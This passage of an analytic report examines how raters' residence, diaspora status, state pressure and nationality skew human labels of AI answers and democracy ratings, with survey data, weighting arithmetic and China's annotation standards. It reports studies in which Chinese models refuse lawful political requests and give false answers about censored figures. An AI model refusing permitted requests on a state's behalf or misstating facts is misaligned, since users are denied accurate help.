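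Displacement and safety may push refugees' views of a ceasefire in opposite directions. A Ukrainian in Warsaw will not be shelled if the war goes on, which could make her less tolerant of calls for a ceasefire than a Ukrainian in Kharkiv. But PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that the people most affected by displacement were the most likely to support an immediate ceasefire, and every refugee has been displaced. PRIO's finding comes from people inside Ukraine, however, so it doesn't show which influence is stronger abroad. A rater who spent last night in a shelter will probably find fewer insults aimed at Russian soldiers offensive than a rater abroad will.

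Language changes quickly in a war, and an emigrant may miss a new insult, as even some native speakers did with "the wonderful ones" in Sudan. Emigrant raters would then label less text as offensive. The opposite can happen with words that have become routine at home. Ukrainians commonly call Russian soldiers "orcs", and someone who has spent two years among Germans may hear more contempt in the word than someone who reads it every day.

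News sources affect what raters believe about the war as well as how they feel about it. In July 2023, Rating Group (2023) asked Ukrainians at home and in Europe how long Ukraine would need to win. Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported that 30% of those at home and 40% of those in Europe said more than a year, while 17% at home and 12% in Europe expected victory within a few months. Different news may explain some of this gap, but whatever the cause, raters abroad would probably be more inclined to see a promise of quick victory as misleading.

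The host country's politics should gradually move emigrants towards local norms. SNS's *The Attitudes and Values of Migrants* (2021) reports that after ten years in Sweden, immigrants attach about as much importance to family, leisure and politics as other Swedes do, while their views on religion and social trust adapt more slowly. In countries where insulting a whole nation is socially unacceptable, emigrant raters should therefore use the label "offensive" more often.

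Emigrants can also become targets. *Armed conflict as a threat to social cohesion* (2024) proposes that a society at war judges those who leave as less loyal than those who stay. If so, a tweet calling refugees deserters would insult eight of Stetsenko's raters but might seem like fair comment to some of the other seven.

### Are diasporas more hardline?

Hall (2016), in *Are Migrants More Extreme Than Locals After War?*, surveyed people in Bosnia and migrants in Sweden at the same time. The results contradicted the common belief that emigrants, who can support a war without suffering its consequences, take more extreme positions than people who stayed. Migrants who settle successfully tend to gain economic security and to identify with more than one group, and both seem to weaken support for wartime ideology. But the surveys took place in 2010, fifteen years after the Bosnian war ended,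 and they can't show whether life in Sweden changed the migrants or whether more moderate people were more likely to leave.

Evidence from Iran differs. In December 2022, during nationwide protests against the government, Maleki and Tamimi Arab asked 158,000 people in Iran and 42,000 Iranians abroad many of the same questions (*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2022 Nationwide Protests*, 2023).

| View | In Iran | Abroad |
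|---|---|---|
| Would vote against the Islamic Republic | 81% | 99% |
| Support the protests | 81% | 99% |
| Want Western governments to put serious pressure on Iran | 73% | 96% |
| Would accept the execution of officials responsible for killings | 45% | 33% |

Iranians abroad were almost unanimous against the government, more so than residents, but they were less willing than residents to see its officials executed. Whether they were more hardline depends on whether the word means rejecting the other side completely or wanting harsh punishment. A diaspora panel might therefore object both to a chatbot answer that treats the government as legitimate and to one that excuses revenge.

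Maleki and Tamimi Arab warn that their figures for people abroad do not represent the whole diaspora. They weighted the answers from Iran to match the population but left the answers from abroad unweighted. Two Persian-language television channels based outside Iran, Iran International and Voice of America, helped to distribute the survey. Their viewers may well dislike the government more than other emigrants do, which would inflate the 99% figure.

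A diaspora's apparent opinion can also depend on who asks. During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, two Iranian American organisations commissioned polls a few days apart. A poll of 450 Iranian Americans for PAAIA (2026), taken from 18 to 23 March, found 58% in favour of the airstrikes and 40% against. A poll of 508 for NIAC (2026), taken from 24 to 27 March, found 33% in favour of the war and 66% against. The 25-point gap in support is far too large to be sampling error. The PAAIA poll asked about US-Israeli airstrikes and the NIAC poll about the United States' war, and different firms recruited the respondents. NIAC also reports that opinion had shifted sharply against the war since its previous poll, but a 25-point shift within a few days seems unlikely.

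Residents of Iran were also divided. In June, *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) found that 42% saw the war as military aggression and 40% as humanitarian intervention. About 42% supported foreign military intervention after the war, which is between the two American figures. A company that recruited Iranian American raters could get a panel either more or less favourable to the war than residents are, depending on how it found the raters.

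### Emigrants as stand-ins for residents

Online platforms have few workers in many countries, as Ayele and colleagues found when they looked for Amharic speakers in Ethiopia. Companies and researchers therefore often recruit by nationality or native language. Opening a task to speakers of the language anywhere solves the shortage, but some of the new raters will have left the country long ago or never lived there.

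Some recent tests of AI models define local raters loosely. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether AI judges notice cultural errors in chatbot answers, required its human raters to have spent at least half their lives in the country they judged, so a 30-year-old who emigrated at 16 would qualify. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of knowledge about many cultures, lists Chinese nationals as its volunteer raters for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. *Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025), which tests models with word puzzles, had seven Spanish-language raters, four of whom grew up in the United States in Mexican families.

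For a word puzzle this may do little harm. For a political question, the error is easy to calculate if the two groups' views are known. Let *R* be the average rating among residents, *E* the average among emigrants, and *d* the emigrants' share of the panel:

panel average = R + d(E − R)

The error is d(E − R), where d is the share of the panel living abroad and E and R are the percentages of emigrants and residents who give a particular answer. Recruiting more people in the same proportions will not reduce it. If half of an Iranian panel lived abroad and its members answered like Maleki and Tamimi Arab's respondents, 90% would reject the Islamic Republic, nine points more than among residents, and 39% would support executing officials, six points less. The panel would overstate residents' opposition to the government and understate their support for executing its officials, so a single correction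 for "diaspora bias" would fail.

No published study seems to have compared how diaspora and in-country raters judge the same AI answers, so the size of *E − R* for chatbot answers is unknown for Ukrainians or any other group.

### How far labels vary by country

The CREHate dataset gives some idea of how much a rater's country can affect the label a post gets. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English-language posts as hateful or not. Five raters from each country judged every post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa on 74%.

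Some of this disagreement would occur between any two small groups. To measure it, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 raters of each post, regardless of country. These groups agreed on about 81% of the posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Country added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. The effect is too consistent to be chance, but much of the variation is between individuals in the same country.

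Raters from different countries disagreed more about posts on local subjects. Pairs of countries agreed on 76% of the posts that Lee and colleagues had gathered from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, compared with 80% of those from an older, mostly American collection. Raters in the United States and Singapore did not find a post hateful when it used a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Only South Africans found it hateful to call the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. The first disagreement may come from raters not knowing the slur, while the second resembles the disputes over Hamas and "Woyane".

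Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched American labels on 81% of the posts and Singaporean labels on 75%. Adding "in Singapore" to the question did not bring it closer to the Singaporean raters. Newer models may do better, but a company that wanted to use one in place of missing residents would need labels from residents to find out.

CREHate can't show how emigrants would rate posts, because Lee and colleagues accepted only nationals who lived in their own country and had spent most of their lives there. Labels from South Africans in Britain could help separate the effects of nationality and residence. If they labelled posts as people in South Africa do, a company could reasonably use emigrants in place of residents. If they labelled them as Britons do, the company would have to recruit in South Africa.

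### Reweighting a mostly diaspora panel

A company that already has a lopsided panel can give some raters more weight than others. Suppose it asks 100 Ukrainians, 80 living abroad and 20 in Ukraine, whether a chatbot's answer about the war is biased against Ukraine. *Four Years On* (Dustmann, Frattini and Piovesan, 2026) cites estimates of close to 6 million refugees and a pre-invasion population of 41 million, which would put about 15% of Ukrainians abroad and 85% at home. The company weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel.

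| | Abroad | In Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 20 |
| Raters who call the answer biased | 24 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
| Share of the panel | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the population | 15% | 85% |
| Weight of each rater | 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.20 = 4.25 |

Without weights, 36 of the 100 raters call the answer biased, so a majority vote does not label it biased. Weighting raises the share to 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 60% = 55.5%, which is a majority.

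The new figure is much less certain than one from an unweighted panel of 100, because each rater in Ukraine now counts as much as 23 raters abroad. The panel's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 27. Even if both groups were random samples, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so the company could not be confident that a majority of Ukrainians saw bias. Maleki's survey of Iran had the same problem on a larger scale. Women gave only 23% of the answers and villagers 5%, and weighting reduced the effective sample size from 31,450 to about 6,211.

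The company also has to decide whether it wants the opinion of residents alone or of all Ukrainians. For residents, the estimate is 60%, based on 20 people. For all Ukrainians, the company needs to know how many live abroad and who they are. NikVesti's *Survey* reports that sociologists warn they lack reliable figures on refugees' numbers, ages and sex. An error in the number abroad would matter little in this example, since the result is 57% if a tenth of Ukrainians live abroad and 54% if a fifth do. The lack of data on age and sex matters more, because without it the company can't tell whether its 80 emigrants resemble the others.

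Weighting also assumes that the people on the panel think like the people they represent. Maleki weighted his sample by age, sex, education, province, and urban or rural residence. The results were close to those of other surveys on employment and on the importance of work and friends. But only 22% called religion very important, compared with 69% in face-to-face interviews in 2020. Iranians may have become less religious in the six years between the surveys, or some may have hidden their views from an interviewer. People who answer an online survey sent through anti-censorship software may also be less religious than others of the same age, sex and province, and weighting by those characteristics would not correct for that.

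Weighting also cannot add people who are missing from the panel. If none of the 20 raters in Ukraine is a soldier or lives under Russian occupation, the weighted result leaves those people out just as the raw one did. Weighting cannot add missing knowledge either. If none of the 100 raters knows that a phrase has become an insult, all of them will call it harmless, and the weighted and unweighted figures will be identical.

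## Raters who answer to a state, or fear one: China and Russia

Weighting also assumes that raters say what they think, but they may not if a government that is a party to the conflict has power over them. Such a government can shape ratings in three ways, all of which can produce the same label. It can write guidelines that require raters to mark an answer as harmful even if they think it is fair. It can choose or vet the raters so that few of them disagree with it. Or it can make raters afraid, so that they give the safe answer without being told to.

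China has national standards that make raters answer to the state and, less directly, give them reason to fear it. The evidence about fear comes mostly from opinion surveys in Russia and China, where researchers have compared what people say openly with what they say when their answers can't be traced.

### What China's standards require

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that a company whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

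Two Chinese national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 set out what is expected of raters. GB/T 45654 covers generative AI services in general, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). GB/T 45674, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers only labelling. The "T" marks both as recommended standards, but GB/T 45654 was drafted for use in registration and testing. A forerunner from February 2024, TC260-003, already named more than 30 risks and, CSET notes, included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

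The standards distinguish functional labels, which teach a model to do tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid risky answers.

| Stage | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Training | Teach raters the labelling rules, typical risks and respect for the law |
| Exam | Test raters on relevant laws, the labelling rules and their ability to spot risks, and let only those who pass label data |
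| Retraining | Repeat the training and exam periodically or after major rule changes, and suspend or remove raters who fail |
| Labelling | Have one person label and another review |
| Disputes | Have an arbitrator make the final ruling and keep a record of it |
| Checking | Have a reviewer approve every safety label, and discard the batch if more than 5% of the safety labels fail |

Eight of the 31 safety risks in GB/T 45654 come under the heading of socialist core values. They include political risks such as subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, alongside terrorism and pornography. The list makes no exception for true statements, so a rater might accept every fact in an answer about a massacre and still have to mark it as harming China's image. None of the four meanings of "balanced" covers this standard, because it judges an answer by its effect on the state.

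The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or harmful content, and to answer all others, including political ones. Companies must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. Raters therefore need to recognise an acceptable account of these subjects as well as a forbidden one.

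The standards are less strict about who the raters are. Neither requires Party membership or a particular nationality or political background, and the company runs the exam, not the government. A rater who privately rejects the official line can pass by learning it, so the exam selects for knowledge and compliance more than for belief. The government also relaxed some requirements after the 2024 draft of the labelling standard, which is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The final version cut the recommended share of safety labels from 30% to 3%, although it added knowledge of the law to the exam. Two police research bodies helped draft the standard, as did companies such as Baidu and Alibaba. Competition between Chinese developers is so intense that CSET doubts whether the government can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654.

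Much of this is ordinary quality control. In their study of Facebook's removal of Arabic posts, Magdy and colleagues also rejected raters who answered test posts incorrectly. But in China the answer key has to follow the government's list of risks.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence

A company that followed these standards closely would probably report high agreement among its raters, but kappa can't correct for an instruction they all received. Suppose a northern ministry orders raters to mark as biased every answer that mentions the monitors' log. If they all obey, their perfect agreement on those answers will show only that they followed the order.

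An exam can raise agreement among raters without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants accept the official account of the war and 40 don't, and the two groups would label a certain answer differently. Two applicants picked at random would agree on it about 52% of the time. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second pass the exam, the raters will be 57 people who accept the official account and 8 who don't. Two raters picked at random would then agree about 78% of the time.

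Once arbitrators have ruled on every remaining dispute, each item has one label, and a buyer of the data can't tell whether the raters were unanimous or the arbitrator overruled most of them. The Chinese standard does require a record of these rulings, so an auditor with access to it could check how often arbitrators overruled the majority, and whether they did so mainly on political questions and in one direction.

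### How Chinese models answer political questions

Published studies have measured the models' answers but not the labels used to train the models. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them on events or people that the government had censored. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

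The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the Chinese models being simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu make no causal claim.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and found a less clear difference between countries. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least as large, and the 18.4-point difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

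Their more convincing test compared each model's responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that were identical except for the place, which changed, for example, from Beijing to Washington or to the fictional town of Kingsport. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

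That last result suggests that raters may have been following a rule against mobilisation, because raters who were merely loyal to the government would have little reason to mark down an answer that helps organise a rally in its favour. The training text could also explain the result. Pan and Xu point out that Chinese censors have removed much of the online discussion of collective action, so models may have had few examples to learn from.

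A state can influence a model without going through raters. Waight and colleagues (2026) show that state-coordinated media in the training data can affect models that the state does not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Both models are American, so China's labelling standards are unlikely to be the cause.

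Russian models show a similar pattern of refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some refusals meant only that the model did not recognise the person, so the rates are an imperfect measure of censorship.

### Other governments' standards

Other governments also influence what raters count as acceptable, but they usually have less control over the raters. American lists of terrorist organisations, for example, helped to shape Meta's rules. In July 2025 the United States issued an order on ideological neutrality in the AI that federal agencies buy. A company whose model fails a purchasing condition loses the sale but can still offer the model to the public, whereas a Chinese company has to register before launch. The American order sets conditions for the product,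 not for its raters, so companies can decide which raters to hire and how to train them. The order could still affect ordinary users if a company sells the same model to everyone.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers can't simply ask people whether they hide their views. To estimate how many do, they can use a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their opinion on any one item.

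Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, describe one from January 2015. They divided about 1,600 Russians into two random groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin. Both groups said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.11 for the first group and 1.92 for the second. Because the groups were random, the three shared names should have received about the same support in both, so the difference comes from Putin:

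estimated support = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When the researchers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The five-point difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that most of his support was sincere.

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 3,000 respondents saw a list with cash payments for poor families, same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion, and for half of them the list also had "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". Support for the war was 68% by direct question and 53% by list. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), used new data and reports a smaller gap, with 71% support by direct question and 61% by list.

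These respondents came from Toloka, a Russian platform where people do small online tasks for pay. A company might hire workers like these to rate chatbot answers. If such workers hide their opinion of the war in a survey, they may also hide it when they use their own accounts to rate an answer about the war.

The largest gaps come from China. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November.

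| Question | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Putin (Russia, January 2015) | 86% | 81% |
| Supports Putin (Russia, March 2021) | 63% | 40–44% |
| Supports the war (Russia, April 2022) | 68% | 53% |
| Supports Xi Jinping (China, 2020) | About 95% | 65–70% |
| Thinks the government works for the people (China, 2020) | 90–94% | About 65% |
| Thinks China's system of government is the best (China, 2020) | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

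Fear also changed how groups compared. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi. In the list experiment, which concealed individual answers, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. A company that compared the open ratings of Han and minority raters could therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order, and recruiting more minority raters would not correct the error.

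Earlier Chinese studies found less concealment. One, which used interviewers, found none, and another estimated it at 5 to 14 points. Carter and colleagues argue that the first study gave respondents too little anonymity because its lists included facts that others could check, such as whether someone attended a weekly sports match.

### What a list experiment can get wrong

Adding an item to a list can lower the counts people report even when they have nothing to hide. Frye and colleagues tested for this with Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear supporting or opposing. In March 2021, 56% said they supported him when asked directly, but the list estimate was 34%. The gap for Putin was about as large that month. The researchers call this effect artificial deflation and don't fully understand its cause. In a later article with data up to mid-2022, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues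 concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

The 15-point gap in the war experiment is smaller than the 22-point gap for Castro, so fear may not be the whole explanation. But respondents who disliked taking risks showed a 20-point gap, while those more willing to take them showed very little. A tendency to undercount longer lists wouldn't obviously explain why the gap was so much larger among cautious people. Conformity may also matter. Among people who got most of their news from television, 87% supported the war when asked directly, but their support as measured by the list was similar to everyone else's.

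If the Chinese lists had lowered counts by as much as the Castro list did, most of the average 28.5-point gap would disappear. That correction may not apply, because the Chinese surveys were online and a related Russian project found that online lists inflated support for Putin. Undercounting that affected everyone equally also couldn't explain why Han and minority respondents reversed order.

Lists don't protect everyone. A person who supports all four items, or none, reveals their view of the sensitive one, and a cautious respondent may count it even without supporting it. Others may refuse to take part. IStories' *Why the Discussion of Putin’s Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024) discusses this complaint about Russian polls. Raters can similarly skip political tasks.

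List experiments also need many people. With about 1,600 respondents, the margin of error for Putin's support in 2015 was about ten percentage points, compared with about two for the direct question. A typical panel of ten raters is far too small. Even a large list experiment gives an estimate only for a group, so a company could learn that its raters were hiding their views but not whose labels to correct.

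### Detecting direction from above

An auditor who suspects that a government has influenced a set of ratings can change the conditions and see whether the labels change.

| What the auditor does | If the guidelines are the cause | If selection is the cause | If fear is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks raters for their own opinion, under their names | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
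| Asks for their own opinion anonymously | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels change |
| Has raters abroad apply the same guidelines | Labels match | Labels differ | Labels differ |

The table presents each cause as if it acted alone, but a government can use all three. The first row resembles the two questions that Magdy and colleagues asked about each post. It would work less well under a repressive government, because a frightened rater who follows official guidelines may repeat them when asked for a personal opinion.

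Raters are hard to keep anonymous on the platform where they work, because the Chinese labelling standard requires detailed logs of each user's actions and the record of a corrected label has to identify the original rater. An auditor would need a separate channel that the employer doesn't run. Another option is randomized response, one of the indirect methods that EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes. Each rater privately tosses a coin, answers "biased" if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 65% answer "biased", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of raters think the text is biased. The estimate is sound only if raters trust the procedure and follow it. The method also protects only those who answer "biased", since that answer may have come from the coin. Anyone who answers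 "not biased" must be giving an honest opinion, so the auditor should have the coin force whichever answer is riskier to give.

Hidden test items can show whether raters treat their own government differently. Liu and colleagues' method for testing models would also work on people. An auditor could mix two versions of an answer about a border war into raters' routine work, one that names the north and one that names a fictional country. A few items should also have a known answer that embarrasses the government, such as one recorded in the monitors' log. If raters mark down only the northern version, they are biased, but this doesn't show that the state instructed them, because the Beirut students were biased without any instruction.

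Timing can help distinguish instructions from sincere partisanship. Under GB/T 45654, companies are supposed to update their banned keywords at least weekly and their test questions at least monthly. If raters accept a phrase on Monday and all reject it on Tuesday, with no news to explain the change, an instruction is the likely cause. To see this, the auditor needs each rater's dated labels, not just the final rulings.

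Emigrants can differ from residents even when no government interferes, so a gap between raters abroad and raters at home is weak evidence that the government is directing residents' ratings. The gap is stronger evidence if it appears only on subjects the government restricts, or if it shrinks when residents answer anonymously. The auditor also has to protect the residents, because a leak of their honest answers could put them in danger.

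## Country experts who score their own governments

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on a country to grade it on matters such as censorship and election violence. About two-thirds of these experts are citizens or residents of the country they grade, so many of them score their own government. V-Dem combines the grades into indices of democracy that run from 0 to 1, and tries to correct for differences between raters when it does so.

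Experts who score their own governments also have a stake in the scores. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas 2024) notes that democracy ratings influence aid and investment, and that Uganda relies on aid that depends partly on them.

### Who the experts are

V-Dem aims for at least five experts for every item in every year. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 experts per questionnaire in each country. The 14 active questionnaires cover subjects such as elections, courts and the media, and most experts fill in only the few they know about. More than 5,000 people have taken part.

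V-Dem judges candidates on their knowledge of the subject, connection to the country, willingness to spend time on the work, and impartiality. It also looks for a mix of professions. At least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, a rule meant to prevent a Western bias. V-Dem makes exceptions when it can't find qualified local experts who are independent of the government, or when taking part would put them at risk.

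V-Dem's impartiality rule excludes anyone with close past or present ties to a party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank. Where impartial people are scarce, V-Dem looks for experts with differing views, so it balances partisans instead of avoiding them. About 70% of the experts work for universities, so a government may pay some of them.

V-Dem keeps the names of its experts on recent history secret, and will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person took part. It does this because some governments might punish an expert or the expert's relatives, and a country that is safe today may not stay safe. Governments also have a reason to influence the scores. V-Dem publishes the individual ratings under anonymous codes, so outsiders can still study where the experts disagree.

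Each expert works alone, so the panel has neither the benefits nor the risks of the discussions in the Tigray study.

### From a hidden level to a grade

For one V-Dem item, experts rate how free a country is from political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). A grade of 2 means killings are occasional, and 3 means they are isolated. Two experts with identical information may disagree about where "occasional" ends and "isolated" begins. The average grade would then depend on which experts V-Dem happened to recruit.

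Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project deals with this. They assume that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings, *z*, which nobody observes directly. An expert perceives it with some error:

perceived level = z + error

The expert then turns this perception into a grade by using personal thresholds. Let τₖ be the highest perceived level to which she still gives grade *k*. She gives grade 3 if her perception is above τ₂ and no higher than τ₃. If σ is the typical size of her errors, the probability of each grade is

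Pr(grade = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

where F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The lowest grade has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit.

Suppose a lenient expert and a strict expert assess a government whose true level is 0.7, with σ equal to 0.5 for both. The lenient expert's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.4 and 1.4. The strict expert demands 0.6 more for every grade, so her thresholds are −0.9, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. The lenient expert gives grade 3 with probability F(1.4) − F(−0.6) = 0.919 − 0.274 = 0.645.

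| Grade | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|
| 4, no political killings | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| 3, isolated | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| 2, occasional | 26.6% | 61.1% |
| 1, frequent | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| 0, systematic | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The lenient expert will most likely give a 3 and the strict one a 2, although they see the same thing. Equal grades can also hide a disagreement. If both give a 3, the grades would count as a match in an agreement coefficient, but the lenient expert has perceived a level between 0.4 and 1.4 and the strict one a level between 1.0 and 2.0.

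### Making the thresholds comparable

If two experts grade the same government and the second gives it a lower grade, the grades alone do not show whether that expert is stricter or perceived a lower level of what is being measured. To find out, V-Dem needs cases that many experts have graded. Several hundred experts have graded a second country over many years, and about 350 have graded several countries for a single date. Few people know enough about other countries to do this, so there is too little overlap to put all the experts on one scale.

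Since 2015 V-Dem has therefore also asked experts to grade short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes. Each vignette contains all the facts needed to answer the question and names no country or year, so an expert on Uganda and an expert on Norway can both grade it. V-Dem tries to write each one to fall near the boundary between two grades, because grades there show most clearly where each expert draws the line. It replaces vignettes that experts rank inconsistently.

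If the strict expert keeps giving a 2 to imaginary countries that the lenient expert gives a 3, the difference must come from their standards, because both have read the same facts. Once the model has estimated that their thresholds are 0.6 apart, it can reconcile their grades for the real government. If we ignore error, a 3 from the lenient expert means a level between 0.4 and 1.4, and a 2 from the strict expert means a level between 0.1 and 1.0. Both grades fit any level between 0.4 and 1.0, which includes the correct level of 0.7.

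The vignettes are optional, and experts who grade any usually get them for only about a fifth of the questions. The model fills the gaps by assuming that an expert's thresholds are likely to be close to the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average close to the world's. It also starts from the average of the experts' grades, weighted by their stated confidence, and moves away from it where the data justify doing so. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not happen where few experts link a country to the others.

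The model also estimates each expert's reliability and gives more weight to those with small errors. It infers the errors largely from disagreement with other experts, so a well-informed dissenter can lose influence, as the lone southern rater would have under a scheme that gives more weight to raters who agree.

### Strictness towards one side

The model gives each expert one set of thresholds for an item, whichever country she is grading. This accounts for an expert who is strict with every country. Pemstein and colleagues concede that the model "largely assumes away" other systematic biases, and that a rater may apply different thresholds to different countries.

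This is hard to repair because the grades in the equation depend only on the difference between the thresholds and *z*. Raising every threshold by 0.6 therefore changes the grades exactly as much as lowering *z* by 0.6. Vignettes solve the problem when an expert is strict about every country, because she applies the same raised thresholds to the vignettes. They don't help if she raises her thresholds only for a country she dislikes.

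Suppose the northern government, the southern government and an imaginary country in a vignette are all at 0.7. The table gives the grade each expert is most likely to choose and the level the model would estimate for the south after many such ratings.

| Expert | Imaginary country | North | South | Estimated level of the south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient with everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Strict with everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
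| Strict with the south only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

The third expert's grades for the vignette and her own government look normal, so the model counts her lower grade for the south as evidence about the south.

A larger panel of such experts would not help. If the model could recover each perception exactly, the 95% interval for the south would run from −0.34 to 0.54 with five experts and from −0.04 to 0.24 with fifty, and neither interval would include 0.7.

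Including experts from both sides helps only if their biases happen to cancel. Suppose the south's true score is 0.7, but three northern experts rate it 0.6 too low and two southern experts rate it 0.4 too high. With equal weights, the estimate is (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.1) / 5 = 0.5. If the model treated the minority's disagreement as error and gave the two southerners half as much weight, the estimate would fall to 0.35.

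The same problem arises over time, because the model holds each expert's thresholds constant from year to year. If experts everywhere became stricter after 2015, their grades would show a decline in democracy even if there had been none.

### Nationals and foreigners

In 2019, Bush and Platas surveyed specialists on Ugandan politics and found that Ugandans rated their country as significantly more democratic than foreigners did. They then compared the scores that nearly 2,300 national and foreign V-Dem experts in 180 countries gave on more than 70 items. Nationals again gave different scores, mostly more favourable, and the gap was largest in the Global North.

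Coppedge and colleagues report the opposite. They tested whether experts' sex, age, education, employment and ideas about democracy predicted their scores. Only country of origin did so consistently, and domestic experts scored more harshly, though the paper does not say by how much. Both results rest on V-Dem ratings, so the answer may depend on which items and years a researcher analyses and how. Correcting national experts' scores by a fixed amount in either direction would be unsafe. V-Dem's model does not adjust separately for nationality, because it groups experts by the country they score. Ugandan and foreign specialists on Uganda therefore start with the same assumed thresholds.

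Loyalty is only one possible reason for the gap. National experts can also follow local newspapers and radio that foreigners never see or hear, and people who grew up under different governments may disagree about what democracy requires. Bush and Platas found some support for all three explanations but took no position on which group is more accurate.

The raters' nationality also affected how much people trusted their scores. Bush and Platas showed policy elites several democracy ratings, including some based on a survey the two researchers had conducted in Uganda. Americans and Europeans trusted the internationally produced ratings more than the Ugandan experts' ratings, while Ugandan experts trusted both about equally. Even if V-Dem could show that local experts were more accurate, some officials who use ratings to allocate aid might still prefer the foreigners' scores.

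### The party-label experiment

Raters can also be influenced by who they think is speaking. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), ten coders each judged 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. The researchers attached party names at random and left some statements without a name, so any consistent difference in judgments between labels had to come from the labels, not the wording.

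Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it was labelled as coming from the Greens. Mainstream centre-left and centre-right party labels had no effect. A populist radical-right label made coders less likely to choose the anti-immigration category, which is odd if they were relying on the party's reputation. They may have expected harsher language from such a party and found the statement mild by comparison.

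The results also suggest that coders relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Such errors are therefore most likely where researchers most need human judgment. The experiment varied the parties but not the coders' own politics, so it is evidence about what coders expect from parties, not about their loyalty to them. It fits the earlier finding that readers see less hostility in a text if they believe a student or an AI wrote it.

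### Have experts exaggerated the decline of democracy?

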